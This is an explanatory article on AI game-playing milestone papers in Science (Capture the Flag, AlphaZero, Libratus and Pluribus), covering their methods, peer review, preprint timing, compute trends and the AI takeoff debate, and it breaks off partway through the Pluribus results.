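# AI capability milestones in Science: AlphaZero, Capture the Flag, Libratus, Pluribus and AlphaCode

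## How Science publishes an AI result, with Capture the Flag as the example

Between December 2017 and December 2022, the journal *Science* published several papers on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that matched or beat people at difficult games and contests. Five of the papers describe Libratus and Pluribus, which play poker; AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess); For The Win (FTW), which plays Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game *Quake III Arena*; and AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding competitions. DeepMind, a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google, built AlphaZero, FTW and AlphaCode. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus and later worked with Facebook to build Pluribus.

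All five are milestone papers, which report that an AI system has reached or passed human-level performance on a recognised task. Forecasters and writers on AI risk use such papers as evidence of how fast the field is moving. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the journal handled the paper before publication and on how much of it was already public.

### What the journal does

*Science* is the weekly journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Its editors reject most submissions and send the rest to peer review, in which outside experts criticise the manuscript and the authors must respond before the journal accepts it. Reviewers of an AI paper can ask whether the comparison with people was fair, whether the numbers support the conclusion, and whether a more mundane explanation would account for the result. They can seldom repeat the work. Training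 the Capture the Flag agents, for example, involved running 1,920 game processes in parallel, which a reviewer would not set up just to write a report. Reviewers don't always examine the data either. Jake Yeston of *Science* said in a talk that the journal arranges data review only as needed, though it hoped to make this more routine.

Rules on sharing partly make up for this, since other researchers can check after publication what the reviewers could not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Science Develops New Data- and Materials-Sharing Requirements* gives 1 January 2017 as the date stricter requirements took effect. All five papers came out after that. According to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), every paper needs a data availability statement, and authors must put all data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository.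 The journal allows exceptions, for instance on security grounds, and the Pluribus team withheld its code.

The journal also draws attention to the papers it publishes. It can put a paper on the cover or invite an outside expert to write a commentary to accompany it. AlphaZero was on the cover, and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote an editorial for the same issue. Reporters receive papers in advance so that newspaper articles appear on the day of publication.

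*Science* can publish a result that the public already knows about. Authors may first post a preprint, a version they release before a journal has reviewed it. Sherpa Romeo's *Default Policy*, an entry in a database of publishers' rules, lists arXiv and similar servers as places where authors may post a manuscript submitted to *Science*, with a warning that posting may count as prior publication and that authors should ask the editor. The public knew the results of most of the five papers long before the journal published them.

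| System | First public | Published by *Science* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | January 2017 (match against professionals) | December 2017 (online) | 11 months |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 (preprint) | December 2018 | 12 months |
| Capture the Flag (FTW) | July 2018 (preprint) | May 2019 | 11 months |
| Pluribus | 11 July 2019 (the paper itself) | 11 July 2019 (online) | none |
| AlphaCode | February 2022 (announcement) | December 2022 | 10 months |

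Pluribus appears to be the only one of the five systems first disclosed in *Science*. The paper was submitted on 31 May 2019 and went online six weeks later, on 11 July. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dated list of notable AI systems, gives the same date for Pluribus, but its dates for the other four systems all fall before their *Science* papers. A forecaster who waited for *Science* would have learned of those four most of a year late, and publication could add only what had changed in the meantime, namely new experiments, altered claims and outside criticism.

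### How the agents learned

In Capture the Flag, two teams each guard a flag and try to steal the other's. A player scores by touching the enemy flag and carrying it home, provided their own team's flag is still there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they hold. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In DeepMind's version, a program generated a new map for every game, so memorising a layout didn't help.

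In the preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), each agent receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels fifteen times a second, showing the view from its own position, along with the game points it has earned. It responds with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It has no map, is not told the rules and has no private channel to its teammate.

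In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward such as a score or a win, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This is difficult in Capture the Flag because a game involves 4,500 actions and ends in a single result. The training also gives later rewards less weight. The DeepMind team used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward seven seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. A victory five minutes away counts for almost nothing, and an agent rewarded only for winning failed to learn anything.

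Game points arrive more often. *Quake* tracks thirteen kinds of event, and its standard scoring gives six points for capturing a flag, two for tagging an enemy who carries one and one for picking one up. An agent trained on those values learned, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players. The standard values are a guess at what helps a team win, and they were not good enough, so the FTW agents had to work out their own.

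Jaderberg and his co-authors trained a population of 30 different agents at once, drawing teammates and opponents from the same 30. Game-playing systems usually train by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves, but the researchers considered this unstable for a team game. The matchmaking favoured players of similar skill, since agents learn little from a game whose outcome is nearly certain.

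The training then ran on two tiers. On the lower one, each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its own expected internal reward over a game,

E[ Σ γᵗ · w(ρₜ) ],

where ρₜ is the game-point event at step t, w is the agent's private table of what each event is worth, and γ is the discount factor of 0.99. On the upper tier an evolutionary process adjusted w, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximise something else: the probability that the agent's team wins. At intervals the program compared two agents by estimating how a team made up of one would fare against a team made up of the other. If the estimate fell below a threshold, which the preprint puts at 70%, the loser copied the better agent's network, reward table and settings. The program then varied the copied values at random, usually by 20% up or down, and left the agent to learn for at least 1,000 games before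 the next change.

Early in training, the agents' reward tables put a high value on picking up the enemy flag. Later that value fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled, and the agents defended their home base more often. Each agent's network had a memory store and two parts, one that updated at every step and one that updated only every several steps. Each agent played about 450,000 games, which The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) equated to roughly four years of play.

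Researchers also measure training by compute, the amount of calculation it takes, counted in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training FTW took 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The figures for the other systems range from 6.6 × 10¹⁶ for Pluribus to 2.4 × 10²³ for AlphaCode, which is more than three million times as much.

### Playing against people

To compare agents with people, the DeepMind team used Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. Elo ratings come from chess, where one person plays another. For teams, the preprint adds up the members' ratings:

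P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the sum of the blue team's ratings minus the sum of the red team's. If both blue players are rated 100 points above both red ones, D is 200 and blue should win about 76% of the time.

Forty people with experience of first-person video games played in five tournaments of eight. Each played two practice games against the game's scripted bots, then seven games with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, who could be human or artificial. Players did not know which were human, and they could not talk to each other. Pairs of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. According to GamesBeat, the agents never lost to an all-human team. A human partnered with an agent beat two agents 5% of the time.

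Individual skill alone could explain the 5% win rate of mixed teams, though Jaderberg and colleagues took it as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met. Two agents should win half their games against two equal agents. Replacing one of them with a person lowers the figure to 5%, which is a deficit of about 510 points by the Elo formula. Replacing the other as well doubles the deficit to 1,020 points, which gives two humans a chance of roughly 0.3%. The results for mixed and all-human teams are therefore about what one would expect if each player contributed a fixed amount of skill. A rating that adds up individual skills could not have shown any special gift for teamwork.

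Forty players who could not communicate are also a weak test of what people can do. In a separate study, two professional games testers who could talk to each other played repeatedly against the same pair of agents. On newly generated maps, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. On one complicated map that did not change between games, they were winning consistently after six hours. They sketched the map, noted which routes the agents preferred and coordinated their flag captures to avoid those routes.

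That second result is probably the most informative in the evaluation, because it shows that the agents did not change their habits once an opponent had worked them out. It was also easy to miss, because the main text of the preprint gives only the 25% figure and leaves the defeat to the supplement. Philip Ross pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that the published *Science* paper also left the fixed-map result to a supplementary document. Kotaku Australia, for one, quoted the 25% figure.

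### What changed between preprint and publication

The obvious objection in July 2018 was that the agents won on reflexes. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for humans. Humans, however, saw a sharper picture, had finer controls and were far better at long range. In response to the objection, the preprint reports a test that randomly discarded some of the trained agents' tags. With their accuracy cut to roughly human levels, the agents still won about 90% of games, but their opponent was a scripted bot of middling skill, so the result is little evidence of how the handicapped agents would have done against people.

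By the time of publication, DeepMind had a better answer to the objection about reaction time. Its updated post, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), reports on agents trained from the start with a visual delay of 267 milliseconds, or four frames. Intermediate human players won 12% of games against them, strong players 21%, and the testers who had looked for weaknesses 30%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did but still captured and recovered the flag more often. These results answer most of the objection and are the main evidence added over the eleven months. It is not public whether a reviewer asked for them.

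The same post reports that DeepMind had since extended the method to the full game of *Quake III*, with more equipment and maps used in professional play, and that agents were "starting to challenge" its own researchers there. The claims also became slightly more modest between preprint and publication. The abstract in *Science* ends on the potential of multi-agent reinforcement learning for AI research, whereas the preprint's had ended by calling the work a step towards "the goal of human-level intelligence".

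Publication also brought critics into the press coverage. In July 2018, Fortune (2018) had mostly relayed DeepMind's account. In May 2019, The New York Times asked Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, who said that the agents were not really collaborating because they reacted to events in the game and did not exchange messages as human players do. He added that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple." Max Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but pointed out that an agent will wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, which makes sense only if it can rely on a teammate to bring the first flag home.

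The agents kept track of their teammates. The DeepMind team found a single artificial neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag, and the human participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other people. In a variant of the game without opponents, pairs of FTW agents captured 37 flags a match, against 14 for pairs trained on the standard points, although better navigation would explain some of the difference. Riedl's point about messages is somewhat weaker for the tournament, where the humans could not exchange any either. It seems stronger for the fixed map, where two people who could talk made a plan against these particular opponents and carried it out. The agents learned useful habits for playing with a teammate over hundreds of thousands of games, but nobody has shown that they could form a new joint plan during play.

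### What forecasters made of it

The AI Index (2018), an annual report on the field, has a section on "Human-Level Performance Milestones", and an article on techyes (2018) names *Quake* Capture the Flag among that year's entries. The report came out in December 2018, five months before the *Science* paper, so the preprint was enough to get the result listed.

The other use is as a data point about training compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute figures for 123 milestone systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. One label on their chart, "Population-based DRL", appears to be FTW. They also identified a separate trend among very large models, starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo at around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. FTW used about a hundredth of that, so it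 isn't evidence for this trend, for which the study is best known.

Writers on AI risk seem to have overlooked it as well. One likely reason is that bigger results came from the same line of work within months. OpenAI's *Dota 2* system beat a team of five of the world's best players in April 2019, while FTW had played against forty volunteers and two testers. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, built on FTW's population training and used about 3,000 times as much compute.

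Laboratories have continued to announce results first and publish them later, if at all. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad through their own channels. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed paper that September. DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs, on its website in July 2024, and *Nature* published the paper in November 2025, a longer gap than for any of the five *Science* papers.

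## AlphaZero: one learning method for chess, shogi and Go

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, had beaten Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, without losing a game. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science*, reported that AlphaZero had won a longer match by a smaller margin, on terms much more favorable to Stockfish.

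AlphaZero developed from AlphaGo Zero, an October 2017 program that learned Go entirely from self-play. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect the game, so AlphaGo Zero turned every position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero doesn't rely on it. AlphaZero also allows for draws, and it uses the same network design and almost the same settings in all three games, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each.

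### How the program learns

Conventional chess programs score a position with features that strong players designed. They look ahead with alpha-beta search, which assumes best play from both sides and skips lines that cannot change the decision. AlphaZero instead scores positions with a neural network and looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search.

The network takes a board position s and returns

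(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p is a list of probabilities, one per move, and serves as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The number v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which start out random.

The search then tests the guess. It follows a series of simulated lines from the current position, and at each step it takes the move a with the highest value of

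Q(s,a) + C · pₐ · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average forecast over the lines that have gone through that move. N(s) counts visits to the position and N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, so a move's score slowly rises while the search tries others. C sets the balance between trying new moves and following up good ones. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates the position and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move.

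Each move's share of the search's visits becomes its probability in a new list, π. Suppose p gives a piece sacrifice a probability of only 5%. If the search keeps finding good positions after the sacrifice, it visits that move more often, and the move's probability in π may reach 60%.

AlphaZero plays both sides of every training game. In the opening phase it picks moves at random in proportion to π, so that the games differ. At the end the rules give the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller:

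l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

- (z − v)² is the error in the forecast. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player lost, it comes to 2.56. A forecast of −0.6 would have cost only 0.16.
- −πᵀ log p compares the network's first guess with the search's conclusion, and is smallest when the two agree. If the search put 70% on a move to which the network had given 10%, that move adds about 1.6. Had the network given it 70%, it would add 0.25.
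- c‖θ‖² penalises large weights, with c a small constant, and discourages the network from fitting accidents of recent games.

A better network makes the search more accurate, and the search produces better move probabilities for training the network. The outcome z keeps the two from simply reinforcing each other's errors, because the rules of the game determine the winner regardless of what the network predicted.

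### The match and its rerun

| | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Score and Elo lead | 64%, about 100 points | 57.45%, about 52 points |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins in 100 games | 91.2% of games won |
| Go against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins in 100 games | 61% of games won |

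A draw counts as half a win, so AlphaZero's chess score in *Science* is (155 + 419.5)/1,000, or 57.45%. By the Elo formula, that is a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52 points.

Chess programmers had objected to the first match within days. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, set out the objections in a statement that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish can recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, but the fixed minute per move made that ability useless. It ran 64 parallel search threads, more than anyone had properly tested, and its one-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was too small for them. The version was also a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under more normal conditions.

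Others pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book, a library of prepared first moves that chess programs often use. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had run on a supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop. AlphaZero had used a supercomputer's worth of hardware only for training, and it played the match on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips for neural networks. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, called the preprint "sketchy" in *Truth from Zero* (2017) and noted that DeepMind had released only ten of the hundred games.

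The *Science* paper addresses most of this. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs, and could manage its own time. ChessBase adds that Stockfish's hash table was increased to 32 gigabytes and that the program could consult tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won a match played from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. DeepMind released 210 of the chess games and pseudocode, an outline of the program that other developers could follow.

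As Romstad expected, draws rose from 72% of games to 84%. AlphaZero's Elo lead roughly halved, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the games are treated as independent, the short match is consistent with a lead of about 70 to 135 points and the long one with 44 to 60. DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero, so nobody can say exactly how much of the first margin came from the match conditions. The central claim still held. ChessBase called the new result roughly the same as the old one and gave the lead as 104 points, twice the correct figure.

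DeepMind was probably preparing the extra matches before any reviewer had seen the manuscript, in response to critics who had read the preprint. Silver and colleagues identify their newer Stockfish as the latest available on 13 January 2018, seven weeks before *Science* received the paper on 2 March. The journal accepted it on 7 November, after what VentureBeat (2018) described as months of back-and-forth revisions. Review may have led to further tests or fuller disclosure, but the reports are not public, so it is unclear how much it improved the paper. The case shows that a preprint can attract useful criticism from people a journal might not think to ask, such as Stockfish's developers.

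The corrected result did not fully displace the original. Garry Kasparov's editorial in the same issue, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), gives the score from the preprint's match: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Kasparov compares chess to the fruit fly in genetics, as a simple subject for studying thought. He argues that because AlphaZero programs itself, its aggressive style "reflects the truth" about chess, whereas other programs reflect their programmers' prejudices. He also warns that AlphaZero cannot explain its moves. Murray Campbell of IBM, who helped build Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, wrote the issue's other commentary. SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes him as writing that the work had "in effect, closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research" and that researchers needed a new generation of games.

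The peer-reviewed paper describes AlphaZero only as a step towards a program that can learn any game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, went further that week, telling reporters that AlphaZero was "a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI".

### Open copies and what became of the lead

Reviewers could not retrain AlphaZero, but volunteers tried to reproduce it through Leela Chess Zero, an open project that began in early 2018 and pools its contributors' computers to follow the preprint's method. The preprint left out several important settings, so the volunteers had to guess them. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019), the *Science* paper set off "frantic activity" among the developers. It supplied the exploration factor C and the rule that the search should treat any untried move as losing.

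The paper also disclosed that AlphaZero stops randomising its moves after the first 15 by each player. Leela had randomised throughout, so its network learned from endgames full of mistakes. The developer Gian-Carlo Pascutto said this would "explain a lot about Leela Chess Zero's endgame problems" in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a chess programmers' forum where the co-author Matthew Lai answered questions. After about ten days of experiments, the Leela project concluded that AlphaZero's parameters were good. These details were probably more useful than the new match scores to people trying to reproduce the result.

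Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of a 2020 championship, according to Chess.com's *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. This was strong independent evidence for the method, since AlphaZero never entered a public tournament. Later in 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network while keeping its alpha-beta search, and it soon overtook Leela. In the 2025 TCEC final, which Chessdom covered, Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela, almost exactly the percentage AlphaZero had scored against Stockfish. Leela came third in the 2026 qualifying division.

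AlphaZero's lasting influence on chess programs is the learned evaluation of positions. Stockfish, the strongest program today, uses networks that its developers train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Silver and colleagues had argued that AlphaZero's result called into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior for such games. The result did show that another kind of search could win, but Stockfish combines alpha-beta search with its learned evaluation.

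### The takeoff dispute

Before AlphaZero appeared, writers on AI risk had begun to argue about what this line of work implied for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks takeoff could be very fast and start from a single project. The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to advance across many firms and products, as the wider economy does. They debated the question at length in 2008, and Yudkowsky returned to it in October 2017 in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff).

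Yudkowsky argued that Hanson expected the need for accumulated knowledge and specialised components to slow any one system down. AlphaGo Zero was trained without centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was stronger and simpler than its predecessors, and it came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he argued that if progress depended on a large market of suppliers, even narrow systems should not have developed this way.

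Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool with superhuman abilities, which computer science already had in methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and in Hanson's experience the difficulty lies in managing that complexity. He therefore took the discovery of another simple tool as little evidence that one last tool would be enough to create such a system. He thought AI with human breadth might take centuries at past rates of progress.

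AlphaZero strengthened Yudkowsky's argument about accumulated knowledge. Stockfish contained decades of human chess expertise and careful programming. AlphaZero beat it without any of that, using the same settings that worked for Go and shogi. Its success in all three games makes the method harder to dismiss as specific to one.

AlphaZero did much less to answer Hanson's question about breadth. In all three games, two players see the whole board, a program can use the rules to simulate any line of play perfectly, and play ends in a win or a draw. In February, Quanta Magazine (2018) made the related point that a learning algorithm needs a goal that someone can state exactly, and that games have one. DeepMind also did not stay far ahead for long. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Within about a year,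 Leela, a volunteer project with neither, was in second place in the top division of TCEC.

### Four hours, 52 points and 5,000 chips

News reports focused on AlphaZero overtaking Stockfish after four hours of training. Romstad called the figure "highly misleading" because of the hardware behind it. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games for each network. The full nine-hour chess run therefore took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip, and the first four hours would have taken more than two years. In *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, Crowder (2018) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AlphaZero played 44 million games in those four hours, but the preprint gives that total for all nine.

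Training time also leaves out the years in which DeepMind developed the method. The improvement in the best program's strength is a better measure of the field's pace. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the historical rate for chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero's 52-point lead over a program that had won its title in 2016 was roughly one ordinary year of progress. AlphaZero won 26 games for each one it lost, but the lead may understate the difference in skill because strong chess programs mostly draw, which compresses the scale.

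Longer records look much the same. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years of earlier progress. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander used similar figures to reconsider an argument he had once accepted, that AI would pass through the range of human ability almost at once. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. AlphaGo, however, was a real leap in Go. AlphaZero showed how quickly a known method can train a strong player, but it did not break the trend in chess.

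In OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez charted the compute used in the largest training runs and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaZero is near the top of the chart, just below AlphaGo Zero, which used about 300,000 times as much compute as the first system shown. Amodei and Hernandez thought that if this growth continued, it would be worth preparing for much more capable systems.

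Training compute kept growing after AlphaGo Zero, but far more slowly than OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months. That trend means growth of more than elevenfold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI's trend would have multiplied compute by more than 500,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, the actual factor was about 60. Even the slower six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues found would have given about 1,800, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero was well above the general trend of its time and that any trend line ending on it would look steep. Pluribus reached the top level at poker in 2019 with a tiny fraction of the compute used in these large training runs.

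### What people built in, and what self-play missed

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that people had supplied the tree search, the rules, and a type of network suited to a grid-shaped board. DeepMind had presented AlphaZero's success as a reason to build less structure into AI systems, but Marcus thought it supported building in more.

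The preprint by Silver and colleagues partly supports him. It lists the knowledge that AlphaZero received, including the exact rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move. But some of the structure mattered little. When the team replaced the board-shaped layout of possible chess moves with a plain list, the final result was almost identical and training was only slightly slower. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves for itself and matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. This weakens the objection about rules, but MuZero still relied on search, so it doesn't weaken the objection about search.

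*The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, opens with AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish and treats the program's unfamiliar sacrifices as a sign that AI can find aspects of reality that human reason has missed. The games do contain ideas that surprised grandmasters, but chess is a poor guide to reality in general because the rules let the program determine with certainty whether an idea worked.

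A program that learns by playing itself trains only on situations that arise in its own games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, an open Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. Its best-known method is to let KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

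Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaZero this way, but the attack also worked to some extent against other programs of the same type. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring.

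## Libratus and Pluribus: poker with hidden cards

Unlike chess, shogi and Go, poker is an imperfect-information game, in which players cannot see the full state of the game. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player holds two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play this game against one opponent and Pluribus to play it against five.

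### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. Suppose Anna chooses first and hides her choice, and then Ben chooses. A chess-style program playing for Anna would look one move ahead and value each of her choices assuming Ben plays his best strategy, picking each option a third of the time. Against that strategy, Rock, Paper and Scissors are all worth zero, so the program may always play Rock. Ben can then switch to Paper and win every time.

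The value of Rock depends on how often Anna plays it. If she plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, Ben wins r − s on average by always playing Paper, p − r with Scissors and s − p with Rock. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless r, p and s are all a third. The value of a bluff in poker also depends on how often the player bluffs. Opponents fold to large bets from a player who never bluffs and call those from a player who always does.

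When Anna and Ben both choose at random, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. In a game as complicated as poker, that player usually wins because opponents make mistakes.

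With more players this guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers on the shore of an island, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the shore is a clock face with three sellers, one might go to 12 o'clock and expect the others at 4 and 8, while another goes to 1 o'clock and expects the others at 5 and 9. Both have worked out a correct equilibrium, but they end up side by side. Nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium for six-player poker either, so Brown and Sandholm dropped that goal and tried to beat strong professionals instead.

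### A blueprint, then finer solving

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to examine. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus therefore starts from a simplified game that treats similar bets and similar hands as identical. For example, it sorts the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups.

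Libratus solves the simplified game by counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, at random to begin with. After each hand it works out what the actions it didn't take would have earned, which it can do because it knows both sides' strategies. Its regret for an action a after T hands is

R(a) = Σₜ [vₜ(a) − vₜ],

where vₜ(a) is what the action would have earned in hand t and vₜ is the average for the strategy the program was using. In the most common version, the program then chooses each action in proportion to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative.

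Suppose the program folds, calls and raises with equal probability, then calculates that these actions would have earned 0, 20 and −40 chips. The average is −6.7, so the regrets are 6.7 for folding, 26.7 for calling and −33.3 for raising. Next time it folds 20% of the time, calls 80% and never raises. In a two-player game, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game. Brown and Sandholm call this average the blueprint.

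From the third betting round, Libratus works out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, without grouping any hands. If it assumed the opponent would keep to the blueprint, it would repeat the rock-paper-scissors mistake. The solver therefore lets the simulated opponent choose, for every possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the payoff expected under the blueprint. The opponent would play on to exploit any weaknesses in the new strategy, so the solver has to remove them.

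Brown and Sandholm tested this on versions of poker small enough to measure exactly. Poker players count winnings in units of the big blind, a compulsory bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt. In one small game, a perfect opponent could win 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the blueprint, 397 after solving without the safeguard, and 10 after solving with it. In another small game, solving without the safeguard did better, so the danger of omitting it varies from game to game.

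Libratus also repaired its blueprint overnight during its match against professionals. It chose up to three opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its blueprint covered poorly, then calculated proper replies to them. Players who looked for gaps in its strategy were therefore helping to close them, unlike the testers who beat DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents after finding habits that never changed.

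### What Pluribus changed

Libratus always solved in detail to the end of the hand, which would take far too much computation with six players. Pluribus looks only a few moves ahead. At the point where it stops, it assumes that each player, including itself, can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or one of three variants that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one kind of opponent scores badly because the simulated opponents can switch strategies, just as a rock-paper-scissors player can answer Rock with Paper.

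Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal little about its actual cards. Unlike Libratus, it did not repair its strategy between sessions.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Libratus used about 15 million core-hours of computing to develop its strategies, while Pluribus used 12,400, roughly 1,200 times less. Brown and Sandholm put the price of Pluribus's blueprint at $144 in rented computing. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, while Libratus had needed 100.

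The $144 covers only the final training run, not failed attempts, salaries or the 16 years of poker research in Sandholm's laboratory. Even so, the drop in computing is large enough to show that the gains came mostly from better algorithms. Facebook AI (2019) presented Pluribus as evidence that cutting-edge research was still possible with modest resources. That was true of poker, where a program can calculate exactly what a different action would have earned, but few practical problems allow this.

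### How convincing the matches were

In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in two-player poker at a Pittsburgh casino, with $200,000 in prize money for the humans. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it beat all four individually and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall. Brown and Sandholm put the chance of such a result occurring by luck at about 1 in 5,000.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, played it in rotating groups of five. In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm adjusted the results with a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards, so the margins below are estimates of skill, not chips won. The p-values are calculated from the rounded margins and standard errors.

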